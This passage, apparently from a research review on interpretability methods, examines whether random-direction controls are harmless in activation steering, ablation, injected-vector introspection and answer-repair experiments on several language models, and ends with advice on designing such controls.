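Finding the tie requires running every mixture through the rest of the network. Converting an early activation directly into logits would be quicker, but Brett found that in Qwen3.5-4B the resulting regions were meaningless in layers 4 to 20 (*Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, 2026). They matched the quality of the model's predictions only in the last two of its 32 layers.

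A further test could rule out the last token as the explanation. It would use two texts that both end in "bank", meaning a riverside in one and a business in the other. Their last activations should be similar after the first layer, but some layers later they will also reflect the context. Janiak and colleagues found that jumps in Qwen2-1.5B were smoother but still clear when they patched after the seventh layer. A jump between the two senses of "bank" at that depth could not come from a difference in the last token. The experimenter would have to use the same follow-up questions here and also patch the earlier positions, which would otherwise keep supplying the original sense.

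## Are random directions harmless in steering and introspection experiments?

Heimersheim worked on most of the plateau experiments, so independent evidence is valuable. Much of it comes from researchers who weren't studying plateaus. They add a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour (steering) or remove a direction from them (ablation), then repeat the edit with a random direction as a control. The random direction rarely produces the behaviour they are looking for, but it often has other effects, which they may miss depending on what they measure.

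### Locating an injected vector

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether three models can report a change to their own activations. Each prompt lists ten words, numbered 0 to 9. The researchers add a vector to the activation at one of the ten positions, or at none, and the model has to answer with the position's number or "none". Only the first output token counts, so the model can't infer the answer from text it has already written.

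Each concept's contrastive vector is the last-token activation on a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, minus the average activation for many English words. As a control, the researchers inject random isotropic directions of the same length at the same layer, 600 per model, over 180,000 trials.

| | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector, in activation norms | 3 | 6 | 5 |
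| Concept vector: correct position | 48.34% | 71.63% | 84.16% |
| Random vector: correct position | 0.84% | 6.71% | 0.00% |
| Random vector: any position | 3.37% | 24.90% | 4.59% |
| No vector: any position | 3.33% | 30.00% | 6.67% |

These doses are large. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so adding one five times as long as the activation turns it by about 79 degrees. Even so, the models reported a change barely more often with a random vector than with none. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what was injected and don't just detect a large anomaly.

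Their figures also suggest that the random vectors affected all three models' answers. If the vector's position had no influence, a model that named a position would be right 10 percent of the time. When they named a position, Qwen was right 25 percent of the time and LLaMA 27 percent. Gemma named a position about 8,300 times and was never right, though chance would give about 830 correct answers, so the vector steered its answers away from the correct position.

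The comparison also favours the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and dose at which concept vectors were easiest to locate, and kept the 300 concepts that each model located best, without selecting the random directions in the same way. Selection can't explain the gap in Gemma, which never located any of its 600 random directions. But isotropic noise is a weak control, since little of it lies along the directions a model is sensitive to. A model might also report a difference between its activations on two unrelated texts.

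However, the models located some concept vectors much less accurately than others of the same relative length, so deriving a vector from activations is not enough to ensure that models locate it accurately. The researchers compared well-located and poorly located concepts in the attention heads that control whether the model reports a change. The largest component of the change in these heads' inputs was only 8 to 22 percent bigger for the well-located concepts, but the heads responded to it 20 to 80 percent more strongly.

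### Steering toward a behaviour

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then computed the average difference between the copies' activations and the original model's. They added this direction to the original model at every generated token, one layer at a time. One control was a random vector. Another was the difference between two directions for "dolphin" built from separate prompts, which comes from real activations but isn't intended to capture any contrast.

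The largest perturbation was 0.93 times the typical activation norm. At the best layer, the owl direction made the model mention owls in 98.3 percent of completions. The dolphin control never exceeded 1.3 percent at any layer, and the random vector never exceeded 3.7 percent.

A low count of owls could mean that the model was unaffected or that it was broken. Vo and colleagues note that some owl directions scored lower at the highest dose because the text had degraded too far to match the keyword. A random vector could score near zero for the same reason. The random vector may also have slightly affected the choice of animal, since its 3.7 percent is about 11 of 300 completions and the unsteered model mentioned owls in none of 300.

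*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on steering, reports that a random vector had "little qualitative effect" on GPT-2-XL over many runs. In its example, the prompt is "I think you're", and the completions with and without the random vector both begin "right. I'm just not sure how to". The normal completion goes on to discuss teaching programming to beginners, while the one with the random vector points readers to a changelog on GitHub. Neither is angry or otherwise strange. Some of the difference in topic could be chance, since GPT-2-XL was sampling its words.

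Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, avoided this problem by having Llama-3.3-70B always choose the most probable token. At layer 40, where the median activation norm is 12.1, Jalal-Kamali computed a contrastive direction for asking a clarifying question instead of answering, and added it at strengths from −12 to 12. The share of clarifying questions rose steadily with strength from 0 to 86 percent, and was 40 percent at strength zero.

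Removing the direction from every layer cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on one set of 50 prompts and from 23 to 5 on another. Removing a random direction left 19 questions in the first set and 23 in the second, but it changed the wording of 42 and 44 completions, respectively.

The two ablations probably change the activation by different amounts, even though both directions have length one. Ablation removes only the activation's component along the chosen direction. In a stream of 8,192 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1.1 percent of the activation's norm, and removing it turns the activation by about 0.6 degrees. The component along the contrastive direction is probably larger. The random ablation is therefore weak evidence that random directions are harmless at the strengths used for steering, and the steering runs had no random-direction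 control.

Exact wording is an extremely sensitive measure, because one changed token can alter everything after it. If each token in a 200-token completion has a 0.9 percent chance of changing, 84 percent of completions will differ, which is the rate in the first set.

### Repairing a wrong answer

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reading-comprehension questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly as originally worded but incorrectly when reworded. To repair a failure, they subtracted the attention output on the reworded question from the output on the original, at layer 54 and the last prompt token, and added the difference to the output on the reworded question. They tried this on 37 failures from 23 questions, with the answer options in four different orders. For each failure, they also tried four directions of each control type.

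| Source of the direction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| The same question | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Isotropic random | 0 of 148 |

The dose is the natural difference for that question, and the controls match it closely. Let h be the attention output before the edit, e the direction of h, u the repair and d⊥ the part of the control direction at right angles to h. The control edit is

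v = (u · e)e + ‖u − (u · e)e‖ · d⊥ / ‖d⊥‖

It adds the same amount along h as the repair does, and the same amount at right angles to h. The two edits therefore have the same length and produce vectors of the same length. If only the edits' lengths were matched, the resulting vectors could differ in length.

Most of the repair's advantage comes from information about the particular question. Directions from other questions did slightly better than random ones, with 10 successes to 4. But those counts are too small to show how much the answer letter contributes, and the four attempts on each failure aren't independent.

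A random direction that fails to repair an answer may still have affected the model, since there was little reason to expect a repair. In a linear model, a random direction and its opposite shift the correct answer's score by equal and opposite amounts, so the average shift over many random directions is zero, however large the individual shifts are.

An earlier test by Hu and colleagues has the same problem. They edited the full residual stream at layer 54 for 72 failures, and each edit was half as long as the distance to the original question's activation. Edits in the correct direction raised the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer by an average of 2.153 logits. Edits in random directions raised it by an average of 0.013 logits but still repaired 2.78 percent of the failures, so some of them had a real effect. The average absolute change would show how large these effects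 were.

Random edits can repair many answers if they replace something harmful. In another test, Hu and colleagues took the difference between the original and rewritten runs and isolated the part that emerged between layers 52 and 54 at right angles to the earlier difference. Turning this part toward its direction in a successful rewrite of the same question repaired 33 of 44 failures (75 percent), while turning it by the same angle in a random direction repaired about 39 percent. The random turn adds nothing useful, but here the erasure effect helps because it removes some of the component that caused the failure.

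The clearest evidence that random directions can do harm comes from Gemma 4 31B. Hu and colleagues found that random edits at layer 38 badly disrupted answers that had been correct, while equally long repairs derived from activations for other questions did much less damage. One likely reason is that repairs for different questions resemble each other, with an average cosine of 0.47 within a type of rewrite and 0.34 across types. A repair borrowed from another question therefore tends to point partly toward the activation for the original question.

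### Damage to ordinary text

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured damage more directly, by perplexity on ordinary text. They steered seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters at every token, three quarters of the way through the layers. They rotated each activation until it had a chosen cosine with a concept direction. Then they turned the part of the activation perpendicular to the concept direction by 0.1 or 0.2 radians (about 6 or 11 degrees) toward another direction, without changing the activation's norm or its cosine with the concept. The larger turn moves the activation by at most a fifth of its norm.

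The table gives the rise in perplexity caused by the second turn, averaged over turns in opposite directions.

| Turn toward | 0.1 radians | 0.2 radians |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions (2) | 4.5% | 18% |
| Concept directions from other datasets (4) | 5.5% | 21.5% |
| Principal components (2) | 8% | 37.5% |

Random directions did the least damage, but a rise of 18 percent isn't negligible. Doubling the rotation roughly quadrupled the damage for all three types, as a linear model would predict, so there is no sign of a plateau. The starting activations may already have been outside the plateau, because the first rotation had moved them away from their natural values.

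On the linear reading, the principal components have about 1.4 times the gain of the random directions, and the concept directions from other datasets have only about 1.1 times. These ratios are rough because there were only two random directions. Shafran and Geva's contrastive directions had a much larger advantage over random directions, perhaps because the layer was different.

### Noise along the path of a text

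In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) treated the activations at successive tokens as points on a path and measured how sharply the path bends. They changed one activation at a middle layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B by a fifth of the distance to the next token's activation. They made 300 such changes per token, then calculated whether a sharper bend went with higher entropy, meaning a less certain next-token prediction.

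They drew the changes from five sets of directions, each closer to the path than the last:

| Directions drawn from | Link between bending and entropy |
|---|---|
| The whole activation space | No reliable link |
| A random plane | No reliable link |
| The top two principal components of activations | No reliable link |
| The top two principal components of the text's own steps from token to token | Clear |
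| The plane of the two most recent steps | Strongest |

King and colleagues suggest that the model's predictions are robust to bends away from the path, but they measured how bending correlates with entropy, not the size of the effect. A random direction could change entropy a great deal and still show no correlation if the changes were unrelated to how much the path bent. Directions that show no correlation may therefore still be harmful. Principal components had no reliable link to entropy in this study but did the most damage in Aparin and Gaintseva's.

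Another of their measurements shows the size of the effect. In Pythia, all five kinds of change left the ranking of possible next tokens largely intact at early and middle layers, but changes along the path scrambled it at late layers.

### Dose, layer and measure

A random edit of about 1 percent of the activation's norm changed most completions, while a random edit six times the norm hardly changed how often a model reported an injection. This suggests that whether a random edit looks harmless depends more on what is measured than on the edit's size, though the comparison is uneven because some studies edit a single position and others edit every token.

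| Study | Random edit, as a share of the norm | Approximate rotation | Effect of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 3 to 6, at one position | 72° to 81° | Position reports no more frequent |
| Vo and colleagues | Up to 0.93, at every generated token | Up to 43° | Owls in at most 3.7% of completions |
| Aparin and Gaintseva | Up to 0.2, at every token | Up to 11° | Perplexity up 18% |
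| Jalal-Kamali | About 0.011, at every layer | 0.6° | Wording changed, behaviour about the same |

Random directions look harmless in studies that count one specific behaviour, but less harmless in studies that measure any change in the text. The plateau experiments use general measures, so a steering study in which random directions don't produce a specific behaviour only weakly supports their results.

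The layer can matter as much as the direction, so a null result at one layer is weak evidence about the others. Hu and colleagues applied correct repairs of equal length at several layers of Qwen3-32B, and the repairs increased the correct answer's lead 20 times as much at layer 54 as at layer 40. Vo and colleagues' owl direction worked only in layers 21 to 28 of 28, so it would have seemed about as harmless as noise if tested at layer 10. In GPT-2-XL, by contrast, Turner and colleagues found that a direction for weddings worked best at layer 6 of 48.

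### Choosing a control

The right control depends on the claim. An isotropic random direction is enough to rule out that any edit of the same length would have the effect. To show that the effect depends on the concept, researchers need controls that are derived from activations but don't contain the concept. Contrastive directions for unrelated concepts are a good default because, like the direction under test, they probably contain a few strong features. Researchers should build them from the same number of prompt pairs as the tested direction and check that their cosine similarity with it is low. If the claim is about a particular example, the best controls are directions from other examples, as in the repair experiment.

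A control perturbation should have the same length as the edit and produce an activation with the same norm. In an ablation, this means removing the same amount along the control direction as along the ablated direction, even if the activation has a smaller component along the control direction.

Perturbations of equal length still affect the model by different amounts depending on their direction. Researchers should therefore also report a general measure of the effect, such as KL divergence on neutral text, and add a second comparison at equal KL divergence, as Luo and colleagues did.

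A few isotropic directions are often enough as controls, because their effects tend to be similar. Activation-derived directions vary more, so more of them are needed. A direction that is no better than the controls has a 50 percent chance of beating a single control, but only a 5 percent chance of beating all of 19 controls. Researchers should also give the controls the same choice of layers and doses as the direction under test, or fix the layer and dose on separate data.
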